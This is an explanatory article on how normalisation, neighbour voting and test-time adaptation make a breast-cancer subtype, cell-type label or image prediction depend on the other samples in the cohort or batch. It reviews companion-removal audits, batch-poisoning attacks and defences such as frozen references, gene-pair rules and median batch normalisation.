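They suggest that a clinic recruit patients ten at a time before using such a test. After each ten, it would draw 100 random resamples of the patients so far, recompute the medians from each, and count how many patients change subtype. Once the count is low enough, the clinic would keep the current medians for all future patients. This uses a companion audit as a rule for when to stop recruiting. The audit can show that the clinic has enough patients, but not that their mix is suitable. A clinic that recruited 300 patients, all ER-positive, would get very stable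 medians but could still misclassify many of the patients.

The problem also affects RNA sequencing, which counts copies of RNA instead of measuring how brightly spots on a chip glow. *Breast cancer clustering integrating complete gene expression profiles and genetic ancestry* (2026) compares two ways to subtype the same 204 samples, which came from 12 projects. One subtyped all the samples together after correcting for differences between projects, and the other subtyped each project separately using uncorrected data. The subtypes differed for 24 samples, or 12 per cent. Because the two calculations differed in both the correction and the other samples included, the change in the other samples may account for only part of the differences in subtype.

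### The case for normalising across patients

Kostka and Spang acknowledge that cross-patient normalisation often works, and its critics have to account for that. González-Montoro and colleagues consider it inappropriate to use signatures like PAM50 without any standardisation. They cite an earlier argument by Therese Sørlie and colleagues that centring each gene is essential because new data must resemble the data used to build the classifier.

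*Prediction consistency and clinical presentations of breast cancer molecular subtypes* (2012), a study of Han Chinese patients, supports this. It compared three sets of genes for subtyping. With two of them, leaving out the adjustment increased the number of tumours that matched no subtype, while PAM50 was less sensitive to it. The effect is more striking in PALOMA-2, a drug trial that admitted only patients with ER-positive, HER2-negative disease, so one would expect most of them to have Luminal tumours. In *Effect of cross-platform gene-expression, computational methods on breast cancer subtyping* (2024), PAM50 without suitable normalisation spread these patients about equally over all the subtypes. After a normalisation designed for this subgroup, many moved to Luminal A or Luminal B.

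Patil and colleagues argue that a rank-based method can skip the rescaling and lose little accuracy. They trained models on data from one make of microarray to distinguish the mildest tumours (grade 1) from the most severe (grade 3), then tested them on the same make and two others, with and without rescaling. A model trained and tested on Affymetrix data correctly identified 92 per cent of grade 1 tumours either way, and 67 per cent of grade 3 tumours with rescaling compared with 65 per cent without. When a model trained on Illumina data classified Affymetrix data, omitting the rescaling raised accuracy on grade 3 tumours from 75 to 87 per cent but lowered it on grade 1 tumours from 87 to 79 per cent.

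These results give no clear reason to prefer rescaling, but performance was sometimes poor both with and without it. A model trained on Agilent chips and tested on Illumina data found only 41 per cent of the grade 3 tumours with rescaling and 34 per cent without. The figures are also group averages, which can hide changes in individual results. Because they concern grade rather than subtype, they don't rule out failures like the one in PALOMA-2.

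### Fixed reference data

Kostka and Spang's remedy still uses information from other patients, but keeps that set of patients fixed. A laboratory publishes its signature together with the values its normalisation produced, so that others can place a new patient on the same scale. With RMA, these values include the average for each position in the sorted list of readings. If the stored averages are 3, 7 and 14, a new chip with readings of 1, 20 and 5 always becomes 3, 14 and 7, no matter who else is being tested. The laboratory also has to store corrections for individual probes, the spots of DNA on the chip from which RMA calculates each gene's value.

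This lowered the median share of differing diagnoses from 18 to 1 per cent, and the share in the worst study from 30 to 1 per cent. The remaining differences probably arose because adding the new patient to the group slightly shifted the averages used for the comparison diagnosis.

Staaf, Häkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *RNA sequencing-based single sample predictors of molecular subtype and risk of recurrence*, point out that using stored values requires a uniform measuring platform that stays consistent over time. Patil notes that the need for a large reference collection is a particular obstacle for the many clinical tests that use custom-made chips. Kostka and Spang mention a simpler option, an older procedure that processes each chip by itself and so guarantees the same diagnosis every time. They found no strong evidence in their data for preferring either approach.

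Someone also has to choose the reference patients. *Comprehensive transcriptomic analysis of heat shock proteins in the molecular subtypes* (2018) used the median of a set that was half ER-positive and half ER-negative. *Machine learning for RNA sequencing-based intrinsic subtyping of breast cancer* (2020) shows that the choice affects PAM50's results and proposes a way to build references that is less sensitive to the initial selection of samples. Subtypes based on such an external reference agreed with published ones for over 90 per cent of patients. Because the agreement was incomplete, two hospitals with different frozen references could assign different subtypes to the same patient, even if each hospital's own results were consistent.

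### Rules that compare genes within one patient

A more thorough solution uses rules of the form "gene A is more active than gene B", which a program can check from one patient's data, without reference patients at prediction time. Patil and colleagues built a replacement for PAM50 from five such rules. Their program tried all 1,225 possible pairs of the 50 genes, kept the one that predicted subtypes best, then repeatedly added the pair that improved the result most until it had five. The rules form a decision tree, in which the result of each comparison determines either the next pair to check or the patient's subtype.

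Patil and colleagues tested this tree on 6,297 patients from 28 datasets, measured on 15 kinds of microarray. It agreed fairly well with ordinary PAM50 on the three main makes of microarray and less well on some older ones. Its subtypes separated patients with better and worse survival about as well as PAM50's did. But they had trained the tree to reproduce PAM50's labels, which depended on the patients in the training datasets. The tree gives a new patient the same subtype regardless of the other patients in the dataset, but it keeps any mistakes it learned from those labels.

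Staaf and colleagues extended this idea using RNA-sequencing data from 7,743 Swedish patients. Their models, called single-sample predictors, use up to 24 rules for each subtype and compare how well a tumour satisfies each set. Like the five-pair tree, they were trained on labels assigned by a profile-based method. In 2,412 patients held out of training, the models agreed with that method for 85 per cent of patients when there were five subtypes to choose from, and for 90 per cent when there were four. They agreed with the commercial Prosigna test for 83 and 80 per cent of patients in two outside groups of about 100 each.

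A hospital that switched to these rules would therefore change the subtype of perhaps one patient in seven, which is similar to the flip rates above. But this would happen only once, at the switch, and afterwards the same data would always give the same result.

The rules only work if the right genes have been measured. AIMS, an earlier single-sample predictor, uses some genes that a commercial test panel doesn't cover. *Determinants of response to CDK4/6 inhibitors in the real-world setting* (2023) reports that removing these genes from AIMS's example data changed the subtype assigned to 52 of 321 samples. Patil and colleagues prepared for missing measurements by fitting separate trees for different combinations of missing pairs.

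Ranking also doesn't help if earlier processing has already changed the order of a patient's genes. O'Connor, Overton and McMahon (2023), in *Validation of In Vitro Trained Transcriptomic Radiosensitivity Signatures in Clinical Cohorts*, examined an index that uses the ranks of ten genes to estimate what fraction of a tumour's cells would survive radiation. They calculated it for the same patients after three different normalisation procedures, one of them RMA. The average differences were at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but differences for individual patients could exceed 0.2. The test doesn't give a flip rate, because it changed the procedure and kept the other patients the same, but it does show that normalisation can change a patient's gene ranks.

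Commenting on *Your (very own) personalized genomic prediction varies*, a 2015 blog post about the Patil study, Steven McKinney wrote that patients with rare cancers can't wait for a laboratory to collect data from enough other patients to normalise with, so a method that needs only their own data has an advantage. Another reader warned that ranks can hide uncertainty. If two genes have readings of 6.1 and 6.0, a tiny measurement error can reverse their order, and the rule's output doesn't show that the comparison was close. A pair rule can therefore pass a companion audit perfectly even if small changes in the target's own readings would alter its result.

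### Practice in 2025 and 2026

BreastSubtypeR, which Yang, Hartman and Sifakis released in 2025, is designed to keep analysts from using PAM50 on unsuitable cohorts. It combines ten subtyping methods and has an automatic mode that checks the cohort before choosing among them. To set its limits, its developers simulated cohorts with different shares of ER-positive patients and found that PAM50's agreement with reference labels clearly dropped when the share was 39 per cent or less, or 69 per cent or more. GSE7390, which is about 68 per cent ER-positive, would only just pass. The software also turns off the profile-based methods when there are fewer than 15 ER-positive or 18 ER-negative samples. It always allows single-sample predictors, because the make-up of the cohort can't affect them.

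In simulated groups where only 10 per cent of patients were ER-positive, the methods the software chose matched the reference labels for 89.9 per cent of patients, compared with 70.9 per cent for the methods it rejected. In groups where 90 per cent were ER-positive, the figures were 84.2 and 66.4 per cent. The reference labels came from another profile-based method, so they are not an independent standard. The simulations drew repeatedly from the same 4,606 patients, so Yang, Hartman and Sifakis could have counted how often each patient's label changed between groups, but they report only average performance.

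Some researchers had already begun to make such checks. *Mapping molecular subtype specific alterations in breast cancer brain metastases* (2022) reports that about 43 per cent of its 90 samples were ER-positive, and that the researchers examined this balance to assess test set bias before running PAM50. Several studies from 2026 adjust for this bias. The trial report *Neoadjuvant palbociclib and endocrine therapy versus chemotherapy* uses BreastSubtypeR with stored reference values for ER-positive, HER2-negative tumours. In *Breast Cancer–Protective Genetic Variant Common in Women of Indigenous American Genetic Ancestry*, the researchers shifted each gene's centring point to account for the mix of ER-positive and ER-negative tumours in their group.

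*Molecular evaluation of residual disease following neoadjuvant chemotherapy in triple-negative breast cancer* takes a third approach. The researchers had 166 post-treatment tumour samples, some of which contained few cancer cells. They added each one separately to the same group of pretreatment samples, normalised the combined data, and ran PAM50. The post-treatment samples therefore could not affect one another's subtypes. The subtypes still depend on the pretreatment group, but the 166 samples can be compared fairly with one another.

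Other recent studies still normalise within their own set of samples. *Identification of a nuclear transcriptional module associated with ERα and E2F/FOXM1 signaling* (2026) centres and scales PAM50 data within a group of 65 samples. González-Montoro and colleagues' results suggest that, in a group of that size, between 10 and 20 per cent of the subtypes could differ from those in a much larger group. *Intratumoral androstene-3,17-dione defines breast cancer subtype and prognosis* (2026) standardises genes across a large cohort, both for PAM50 and for a score that averages 11 genes to estimate how fast a tumour is growing.

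Such scores usually rely on z-scores. A z-score is a patient's reading minus the cohort's mean for that gene, divided by the cohort's standard deviation. Aybey and colleagues average z-scores for their interferon signatures, and found that patients who responded to immunotherapy scored higher on one of the signatures than non-responders, in cohorts with three types of cancer. Comparing patients within one cohort is reasonable because the same means and standard deviations apply to everyone. A doctor who applied a fixed cut-off to one new patient's score would face the same problem as with PAM50, unless the laboratory kept using the original means and standard deviations.

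## Single-cell annotation when companion cells are removed

In the breast-cancer studies, other patients influenced a result through the rescaling of gene readings. Programs that name cell types can add another influence, because many of them label each cell by a vote among similar cells. In *CohortHijack*, published in August 2026, Vashagh and Vashagh removed some of the cells around a target and checked whether the target's label changed. Their study contains the most explicit statement of the companion audit, and they have also applied the idea to heartbeats.

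### A cell's own evidence and its neighbours'

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity separately in each of thousands of cells from a blood or tissue sample. It produces a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene, but the table doesn't include the cells' types. Assigning a type to each cell is called cell-type annotation. Biologists can do this by hand, using genes known to be active in only one type, but the work is slow and experts may disagree. Most annotation programs learn from cells that experts have labelled, then give each new cell a probability for every type.

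A cell contains little RNA and sequencing misses much of it, so a gene's count can be zero in a cell where the gene was active. Many programs therefore also use data from the most similar cells.

Vashagh and Vashagh built a program that combines the two kinds of evidence in a simple formula. Let p be the probability of some type according to the cell's own readings, and let h be the average probability of that type among its k nearest neighbours, the cells whose readings are most similar. The refined probability is

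r = (α · p + λ · h) / (α + λ)

where α is the weight of the cell's own evidence and λ is the weight of the neighbours' evidence. The program calculates r for every type and picks the highest.

Suppose there are only two types, A and B, the weights are equal, and k is 5. The target's own probability of being type A is 0.55. Its neighbours' probabilities for type A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The refined probability is (0.55 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.525, so the program labels the target A. If the neighbour at 0.9 is removed, the next-nearest cell takes its place, with a probability of 0.4 for type A. The neighbours' average falls to 0.4, the refined probability falls to 0.475, and the label changes to B. The target's readings have not changed, and its base prediction is still A.

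Removing another cell can undo the flip. If the neighbour with a probability of 0.1 is also removed and its replacement has a probability of 0.7, the average rises to 0.52 and the refined probability to 0.535, so the target is labelled type A again.

In most of their experiments, Vashagh and Vashagh weighted each neighbour by its own highest probability, so that confident neighbours count more. A neighbour at 0.9 or 0.1 counts 1.8 times as much as one at 0.5. With this weighting, the refined probability in the example is still 0.525 before any removal and about 0.467 after the first.

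The formula also shows, without a search through altered cohorts, which cells keep their label under any removal. If a cell's base prediction puts type A ahead of every other type by a margin m, the worst case is that all its neighbours assign probability 1 to the same other type. The refined margin then falls to (α · m − λ) / (α + λ), which is still positive if m is larger than λ/α. For example, if the neighbours have half the weight of the cell's own evidence, any cell with a base margin above 0.5 keeps its label whatever happens to its companions. With equal weights, which Vashagh and Vashagh used in their main experiments, no cell has this guarantee.

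### Which companions matter

The experiments used two public datasets. PBMC3K contains immune cells from human blood, and most of its cell types are easy to tell apart. Paul15 contains developing blood cells from mouse bone marrow, many of them partway between one type and the next. Vashagh and Vashagh trained a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 65 per cent of each dataset. Both classifiers use a weighted sum of a cell's readings. The remaining 35 per cent of each dataset served as the cohort, and each cell had 25 neighbours.

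They ran each combination of dataset and classifier three times with different random seeds, choosing 100 targets in each run, or 1,200 in total. They then removed between 0.5 and 10 per cent of the companions in one of three ways: at random, starting with those nearest the target, or only from cells with the same refined label as the target. They repeated the random removal ten times for each target and percentage. The table gives the flip rates when 5 per cent of the companions were removed.

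| | Random | Nearest cells | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul15, linear SVM | 1.63% | 11.33% | 17.39% |
| Paul15, logistic regression | 1.37% | 9.33% | 15.00% |
| PBMC3K, linear SVM | 0.37% | 4.67% | 5.67% |
| PBMC3K, logistic regression | 1.33% or less | 1.33% or less | 1.33% or less |

Collateral change stayed below about 1.1 per cent on average.

The random baseline is low because removing 5 per cent of the cohort at random takes away, on average, only 1.25 of a target's 25 neighbours. Nearest-cell removal can take away all of them. Paul15 has 2,730 cells, so the cohort had roughly 950 and the removal budget was about 47. Removing the 47 nearest cells eliminates all 25 neighbours and the next 22 cells, leaving the target with neighbours that had ranked about 48th to 72nd. Nearly nine in ten targets still kept their label, presumably because the more distant cells were mostly of the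 same type or because the target's own evidence was strong enough.

Same-label removal does more damage because it takes away only cells that support the current label. Even a 5 per cent budget can remove nearly all of a group. Paul15 divides its cells into 19 groups, so an average group would have about 50 cells in the cohort, and the budget is 47. A careless quality filter might do that to one fragile cell type, but an analyst should notice such a serious loss.

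Vashagh and Vashagh suggest that Paul15 was less stable because its cell populations overlap, which gives the neighbours more influence. That seems right, although PBMC3K also has fewer and larger groups, so the same budget removes a smaller share of each. These explanations are hard to separate with only two datasets.

### Searching for a few cells that change the label

A search can do better than a fixed rule because it can adjust to the effect of each removal. On Paul15, Vashagh and Vashagh's basic search selected up to 120 cells around the target and divided them into groups of three. In each of up to 15 rounds, it tried removing each group and kept the removal that brought the target closest to a flip. It flipped 18.0 per cent of the SVM's targets and 13.7 per cent of the logistic regression's.

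This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best immediate step and never puts a cell back, so it can get stuck. In the example above, removing the neighbour at 0.1 looks useless or harmful at first, and whether it helps later depends on which cells replace the removed ones. Grouping also makes the search harder, because a cell whose removal would help may share a group with two whose removal would not. Adding more candidate cells changes the groups and creates more chances to take a bad step, which is probably why the larger search that Vashagh and Vashagh tried did worse.

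A multi-start search, which runs the greedy search eight times with the candidates in different orders, gave better results. It flipped 24.33 per cent of the SVM's targets and 19.67 per cent of the logistic regression's. A beam search, which keeps the four most promising sets of removals at each step instead of one, flipped 19.33 and 15.67 per cent, respectively.

The successful searches needed few removals. The multi-start search removed a median of 0.64 per cent of the cohort (about six cells) with the SVM and 1.27 per cent (about 12 cells) with the logistic regression. Among the other cells checked, fewer than 0.4 per cent changed label on average. An analyst who looked only at the overall numbers of each cell type would be unlikely to notice the changes.

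The search had far more attempts than a single random draw. It had 40 groups to try in the first round, 39 in the second and so on, which adds up to 520 altered cohorts over 16 rounds and about 4,000 over eight starts. But the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference from the random baseline, because nearest-cell removal involves no search and still flipped about seven times as many targets as a random draw.

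### How far the figures apply

The 24.33 per cent figure applies only to the targets, which were all correctly labelled cells with fairly low confidence, and not to all cells in Paul15. The multi-start search flipped 73 of the SVM's 300 targets, or about 24 in each run, so at least 2.6 per cent of a cohort of about 950 cells could be flipped. The true share could be much higher, because the search covered only the targets. Vashagh and Vashagh also found that confidence did not consistently predict which cells would flip, so one can't assume that the confident cells were all safe.

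Since every target started with the correct label, every flip in this experiment was an error according to the dataset's labels. Paul15's labels are a somewhat less reliable standard because they come from clustering the same cells, and two neighbouring clusters can be successive stages in the development of one kind of cell. Some of the Paul15 flips may have only changed a cell's label from one stage to the next.

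Vashagh and Vashagh also varied λ, the weight of the neighbours' evidence. No predictions flipped with λ at zero. The formula guarantees this, because r then equals p, although they present it as confirmation that the neighbours caused the other flips. The results at higher weights are more informative. As λ rose to 2, which gives the neighbours' evidence twice the weight of the cell's own, the flip rate on Paul15 rose to 31.77 per cent for the SVM and 32.67 per cent for the logistic regression. The effect persisted when they changed the number of neighbours or switched to equal votes. Nearest-cell removal worked better with smaller neighbourhoods, as one would expect, because the same budget then replaces more of the vote.

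A more serious limit is that Vashagh and Vashagh wrote this program for the experiment. Its flip rates depend on their choice of weights, and they do not compare the flips with the accuracy that the neighbours' evidence adds. The program also kept each cell's processed readings and base prediction fixed, and recalculated only the neighbours and the vote. This isolates the effect of the vote well, but ordinary software often recalculates much more when the cohort changes.

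### Majority voting in CellTypist

CellTypist is an established annotation program that uses logistic regression and comes with models for immune cells and several tissues. By default, it labels each cell independently, according to the official CellTypist tutorial. Majority voting is an optional second stage.

The source code of CellTypist shows why other cells can't affect the base prediction. The program rescales the cell's readings with means and standard deviations stored in the trained model, so it never uses the cohort's own averages. This is the "frozen" approach from the breast-cancer studies. Majority voting, in contrast, uses the whole cohort at every step:

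1. It selects up to 2,500 genes whose activity varies most across the cohort.
2. It rescales these genes using the cohort's values and summarises them in 50 combined measurements.
3. It links each cell to its nearest neighbours, with the number set to 10.
4. It divides the linked cells into many small clusters.
5. It gives every cell in a cluster the most common base prediction in that cluster.

Besides taking away one vote, removing a cell can therefore change which genes are used, which cells are neighbours and where the boundaries between clusters fall. If the data file already contains links between neighbours, however, CellTypist uses those and skips the first three steps. An auditor has to decide whether to delete these links before each run, because the two choices test different things.

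Majority voting both helps and harms in the tutorial's example of 2,000 immune cells. One cell was originally labeled "neutrophil-myeloid progenitor", an immature form of some white blood cells. The base prediction was a stem cell, with a confidence of only 0.15, and the vote changed this to the original label. Another cell was originally labeled "plasma cell", and the base prediction agreed with a confidence of 0.96. But the cell was in a cluster where another type was more common, so the vote changed its label to gamma-delta T cell.

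Vashagh and Vashagh tested majority voting on 1,200 cells from PBMC3K, again with three seeds. In each run they chose ten "context-sensitive" targets, for which the vote had overruled the base prediction, and ten "initially stable" targets, for which the two agreed, giving 60 targets in total. They removed 1 or 2 per cent of the other cells (about 12 or 24), and CellTypist rebuilt its clusters each time.

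| Cells removed | Context-sensitive targets, 1% budget | Context-sensitive targets, 2% budget | Initially stable targets, 1% budget | Initially stable targets, 2% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.67% | 27.33% | 4.00% | 5.33% |
| Nearest to the target | 46.67% | 40.00% | 3.33% | 10.00% |
| Same voted label as the target | 46.67% | 50.00% | 6.67% | 3.33% |

No base prediction changed in any of the 840 evaluations, so majority voting caused all the flips. This result was expected from the code, but it confirms that the test altered nothing else.

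In the random baseline, removing about 12 of 1,200 cells flipped context-sensitive targets more than a quarter of the time, whereas randomly removing 5 per cent of cells flipped fewer than 2 per cent of targets in the purpose-built program. Such flips could occur without an adversary, because two analysts with slightly different quality cut-offs could easily end up with datasets that differ by 12 cells.

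Doubling the budget from 12 to 24 removals lowered the flip rate in two of the six comparisons. When the nearest cells were removed, for example, it fell from 46.67 to 40.00 per cent. This is a difference of two cells, since the nearest-cell and same-label rates are based on only 30 targets per group. Small numbers might explain the decreases, but another possible reason is that each removal leads to a new set of clusters, so a target whose label flipped after 12 removals may flip back after 24.

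CellTypist's results are much weaker evidence of a targeted attack. Removing a few cells also changed the voted label of about 10 per cent of the other cells, which is as high as the highest flip rate among the initially stable targets. The removals reshuffled the clusters in general, affecting many cells besides the chosen targets. Vashagh and Vashagh accept this and describe the result as real instability but not a fully localised attack.

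Some of the reshuffling may not depend on which cells are missing, because almost any small change to the data could lead the clustering method to a different set of clusters. Vashagh and Vashagh don't report rerunning the unaltered cohort with different random seeds, which would control for this. If that alone changed 10 per cent of labels, the clusters would be arbitrary in places, and the missing cells would matter much less.

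A flip in CellTypist is also not necessarily an error. Context-sensitive targets are by definition cells that the vote has overruled, perhaps wrongly, as with the plasma cell in the tutorial. If removing some companions had restored that cell's plasma-cell label, the audit would have counted a flip even though the label had improved. The study does not report how many flips moved towards the reference label and how many away from it, so its CellTypist figures measure how unstable the labels were, not how often they were wrong.

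### Cell types from gene scores

A cell's label can depend on the other cells in the dataset even without voting. Another common method scores a cell on several lists of genes, one for each cell type, and picks the type with the highest score. The score is usually the average activity of the listed genes minus the average activity of a set of control genes. The software chooses control genes whose average activity across the whole dataset is similar to that of the listed genes. Changing the companion cells can therefore change the control genes and the cell's score.

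Ciernik, Kraft and colleagues (2026) compared eight such methods in *Robust and efficient annotation of cell states through gene signature scoring*. They scored cells from colorectal and oesophageal cancers twice, once with each patient sample on its own and once with all the samples together. In most cases, scores varied less between samples when all the samples were scored together, and they recommend doing this with any method that uses control genes. The comparison kept each cell's readings fixed and changed the cells scored alongside it, so it could have produced a flip rate, but they report how the scores were distributed, not how many cells would have changed type.

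They classify seven of the eight methods as dependent on the number of cells and the mix of cell types. The exception is UCell, which ranks the genes within each cell, much as the gene-pair rules for breast cancer do. But UCell's scores for different cell types are not on comparable scales, so the highest score does not reliably indicate the right type. Of the eight methods, only the researchers' own, Adjusted Neighborhood Scoring, gave comparable scores, and it is one of the seven that depend on the other cells.

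### Reporting how stable a label is

Annotation software rarely reports how much a label depends on the cohort. scDiagnostics, a package for checking annotations, describes the usual output of reference-based tools as a cell type and a confidence score. Vashagh and Vashagh recommend that programs also report the base and refined predictions separately and mark the cells where they differ. This takes almost no extra computation, since the program has already calculated both. In their CellTypist test, this check would have marked every context-sensitive target, the group whose labels flipped far more often.

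CellTypist already lets users set a minimum share of a cluster that the most common cell type must reach before the whole cluster takes its label. The program labels any cluster below that minimum "Heterogeneous". With a minimum of 50 per cent, for example, a type that made up 30 per cent of a cluster would not become the label for all of it. The default minimum is zero, so the setting has no effect unless the user changes it.

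Vashagh and Vashagh propose a more thorough remedy, repeated annotation. An analyst would draw perhaps 100 random subsets of the cohort, each including the target, and annotate each one. The stability of the target's label is the share of runs in which the target gets the same label as it does in the full cohort. If 83 of 100 runs agree, the stability is 83 per cent, and the analyst might report only "T cell" rather than a specific subtype.

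Researchers already use a similar approach to choose clusters. *Selecting single cell clustering parameter values using subsampling-based robustness metrics* presents chooseR, which clusters 100 random subsets of the data, records how often cells end up in the same cluster, and uses the result to decide how finely to divide the cells. *StabCell*, a 2026 preprint, applies a related idea, stability selection, to find clusters and the genes that distinguish them. Both concern clusters as a whole, but the same repeated runs could also provide a stability score for each cell's label with little extra computation.

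Random subsets would work well for CellTypist, since random removals were enough to reveal its instability, but they would miss much of what the search found in Paul15. At a 5 per cent budget, 1.63 per cent of 3,000 random draws flipped the SVM's label. That is 49 flips, so the draws flipped at most 49 of the 300 targets. The multi-start search flipped 73 of the same targets, so at least 24 of those 73 kept their label in all ten random draws. A stability report based on those draws would have listed these 24 or more targets as 100 per cent stable. More draws would catch some of them, but a random subset is unlikely to omit the six particular cells whose removal changes the label.

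Random subsets also leave the mix of cell types roughly unchanged. If the concern is that a filter removes one fragile type, some subsets should contain fewer cells of that type. For instance, an analyst could remove a fifth of the cells of one type at a time and record which labels change.

### Models that read sets of cells

The programs above use companion cells in a separate stage that a user can switch off, but some newer models use other cells from the start. Stack, a model trained on 149 million cells, produces a representation of each cell "informed by the cells in its context", according to Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Model*. This representation is a list of numbers that summarises the cell for later steps, such as choosing its type. The package page for Arc Institute's *Stack* describes the model's input as a block of the table of cells and genes, so a cell's representation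 may depend on which other cells share its block.

*CellMSA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads each cell alongside companions selected for it. In training, each target cell has 40 companions: 16 of the same type from the same laboratory batch, 16 of the same type from other batches, and eight from related types. The model uses how genes vary together across these cells to interpret the target. Zhao and colleagues borrowed the idea from protein-structure models, which compare a protein with related proteins from other species. When they test the model on new cells, whose types must not be given to the model in advance, they choose companions with similar gene activity.

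The companions improve average performance. In one test, the model classified kidney cells as normal, injured or severely injured. Its accuracy was 95.8 per cent with the full set of companions, 92.9 per cent with companions from the same batch only, and 87.8 per cent with none. Accuracy rose with the number of companions and levelled off at about 40.

These figures also show that many individual labels depend on the companions. If accuracy on the same cells differs by eight percentage points with and without companions, at least 8 per cent of the cells received different labels. The share could be larger, because some cells may have gone from right to wrong, offsetting others that went from wrong to right. Zhao and colleagues train a small classifier on the model's representations and probably trained a new one for each version, so this share is not quite a flip rate. A companion audit would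 also keep the classifier fixed.

The choice of companion cells also affects performance. In a test on bladder cells, Zhao and colleagues measured how well the model removed differences between donors while keeping cell types distinct. When they chose companions without using known cell types, the model's overall score fell from 0.748 to 0.688, and Stack's fell from 0.698 to 0.600. These scores are also averages over the dataset.

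Zhao and colleagues tested the model's stability by changing each cell's own input data. They deleted up to half of the active genes from each cell's readings and found that the representations stayed very similar, with an average correlation of 0.972. This result does not show how the model would respond if some of the 40 companions were removed.

Indirect evidence from a different model suggests that losing a few companions might not always matter much. STATE uses a set of untreated cells to predict how cells will respond when researchers switch off a gene or add a drug. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the part of STATE that makes the prediction with a simple linear method that received only the average of the untreated cells' representations, along with codes for the treatment and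 the batch. On average, the two performed about equally well. If the average of the untreated cells carries most of the useful information, removing one cell from a large set should change the prediction only slightly. The paper did not test this, because it altered the model's internal calculations without removing or swapping any untreated cells. STATE also predicts gene activity instead of a cell type, so an audit would have to measure how much the prediction changes instead of checking whether a label changes.

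As of December 2026, there appears to be no published audit that changes only the companions while keeping the cell and one of these trained models fixed. CellMSA would be a convenient place to start because its companions form an explicit list of 40. An auditor could remove each one in turn and let the next most similar cell take its place, which would require only 40 runs per target.

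## Medical image models that adapt to the batch they are given

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts to the unlabelled images it is about to classify, so an image's companions change the model itself. In the single-cell programs, companions added votes to a prediction or formed part of the model's input.

Adaptation can make a model much more accurate. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small everyday photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other faults. When the faults were most severe, a method called TENT raised the share of images classified correctly from 56 per cent, without adaptation, to 81 per cent.

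### How a model adapts

Each layer of a neural network produces activations, numbers that measure how strongly various patterns appear in an image. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from the activations for each pattern and divides the result by a standard deviation. The simplest form of adaptation computes both from the incoming batch.

Suppose four images have activations of 2, 1, 0 and 1 for some pattern. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the first image's normalized value is (2 − 1) / 0.707 = 1.41. If the last image's activation is 5 instead, the mean rises to 2 and the first image's normalized value falls to 0. With a stored mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.707, it would be 1.41 in both batches.

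This is the same kind of calculation as normalising gene expression across patients, but a network repeats it in many layers, and each layer passes the altered values on to the next. Real networks also average over every position in every image. A companion image supplies a quarter of the values behind each mean in a batch of four but less than 2 per cent in a batch of 64, so replacing an ordinary companion should matter less in a large batch.

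The second form of adaptation also updates some of the model's weights. After normalising an activation, a network multiplies it by one learned number and adds another. TENT adjusts these two numbers to make the model's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each class. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 if both probabilities are 50 per cent, and 0.33 if they are 90 and 10 per cent. TENT lowers the average entropy over the batch, so the other images in the batch help to determine how the weights change.

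Images outside the current batch sometimes affect a prediction too. *Test Time Training for 4D Medical Image Interpolation* (2025) describes three schemes. A model can adapt to all the test images before it makes any prediction, start over with each batch, or carry its adjustments from one batch to the next. With the last scheme, scans from patients seen earlier in the day can affect the result, and an auditor who changed only the current batch would miss their influence.

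### Altering a few images in the batch

In 2023, Wu and colleagues described the Distribution Invading Attack, which changes a model's prediction for a target image by altering a few other images in its batch and leaving the target itself unchanged. They tested it on ImageNet-C, another collection of everyday photographs with artificial faults. When they altered 5 per cent of the batch, the model gave the target a wrong label they had chosen in over 92 per cent of attempts.

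This was a direct test of fixed inputs, but none of the images were medical. It was also close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the model's weights, could see the other images in the batch, and could change the chosen companions in any way that still produced a valid image. The attack also worked when the altered images had to look inconspicuous. Still, the attacker optimised the companions to do harm, so the 92 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often two ordinary batches of scans would give a patient different results.

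In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) tested attackers with more realistic access. Their attacker knew only the model's original weights and its outputs for the attacker's own images, could not see other users' images, and had to submit images alongside theirs during normal operation. Under these conditions, adaptation methods were "more robust than previously believed", although a new attack designed for this setting still did more damage than earlier ones.

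Hiding the current weights gave little protection, because the attacker could train a substitute model on the real model's answers, and attacks prepared on the substitute worked about as well as those prepared on the real model. Su, Li and colleagues measured the error rate over all the other users' images, so their results don't show how often a particular image changed label. Their restrictions on the attacker matter less for an audit than for security, since a hospital's own auditor has both the model and the images.

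### Making the statistics harder to move

Wu and colleagues tried a defence that mixes the batch's statistics with those stored during training. In the example above, an equal mix would raise the mean to only 1.5, instead of 2, when the companion changed.

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace the batch mean with the batch median. The "Med" stands for median, not medicine. They prove that a single altered value can move the mean by any amount, whereas the median stays within the range of the unaltered values as long as those are the majority. For activations of 2, 1, 0 and 5, the mean is 2 and the ordinary median is 1.5. If the 5 becomes 500, the mean rises to about 126 and the median stays at 1.5.

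The protection is incomplete because MedBN still measures the activations' spread by averaging their squared distances from the median. With the companion at 5, this spread is 1.94 and the first image gets (2 − 1.5) / 1.94 = 0.26, well below its original 1.41. With the companion at 500, the spread is about 249 and the first image gets almost 0. Park and colleagues also tried using a median instead of an average to measure the spread. This defended well but made the model substantially less accurate, so they kept the average.

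MedBN withstood attacks better than earlier defences in every case tested, across three sets of everyday images, seven adaptation methods and four kinds of attack. Its loss of accuracy when there was no attack was negligible. Filtering out images with uncertain predictions worked poorly, because the model's predictions for the malicious ones tended to have high confidence. In one test, 20 per cent of the images in each batch were malicious, and after filtering they still made up at least 15 per cent.

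A median can limit the effect of a few extreme images, but it protects much less against a change in the mix of patients. If most patients in one batch are healthy and most in the next are seriously ill, the median will shift too.

### Batch size in medical studies

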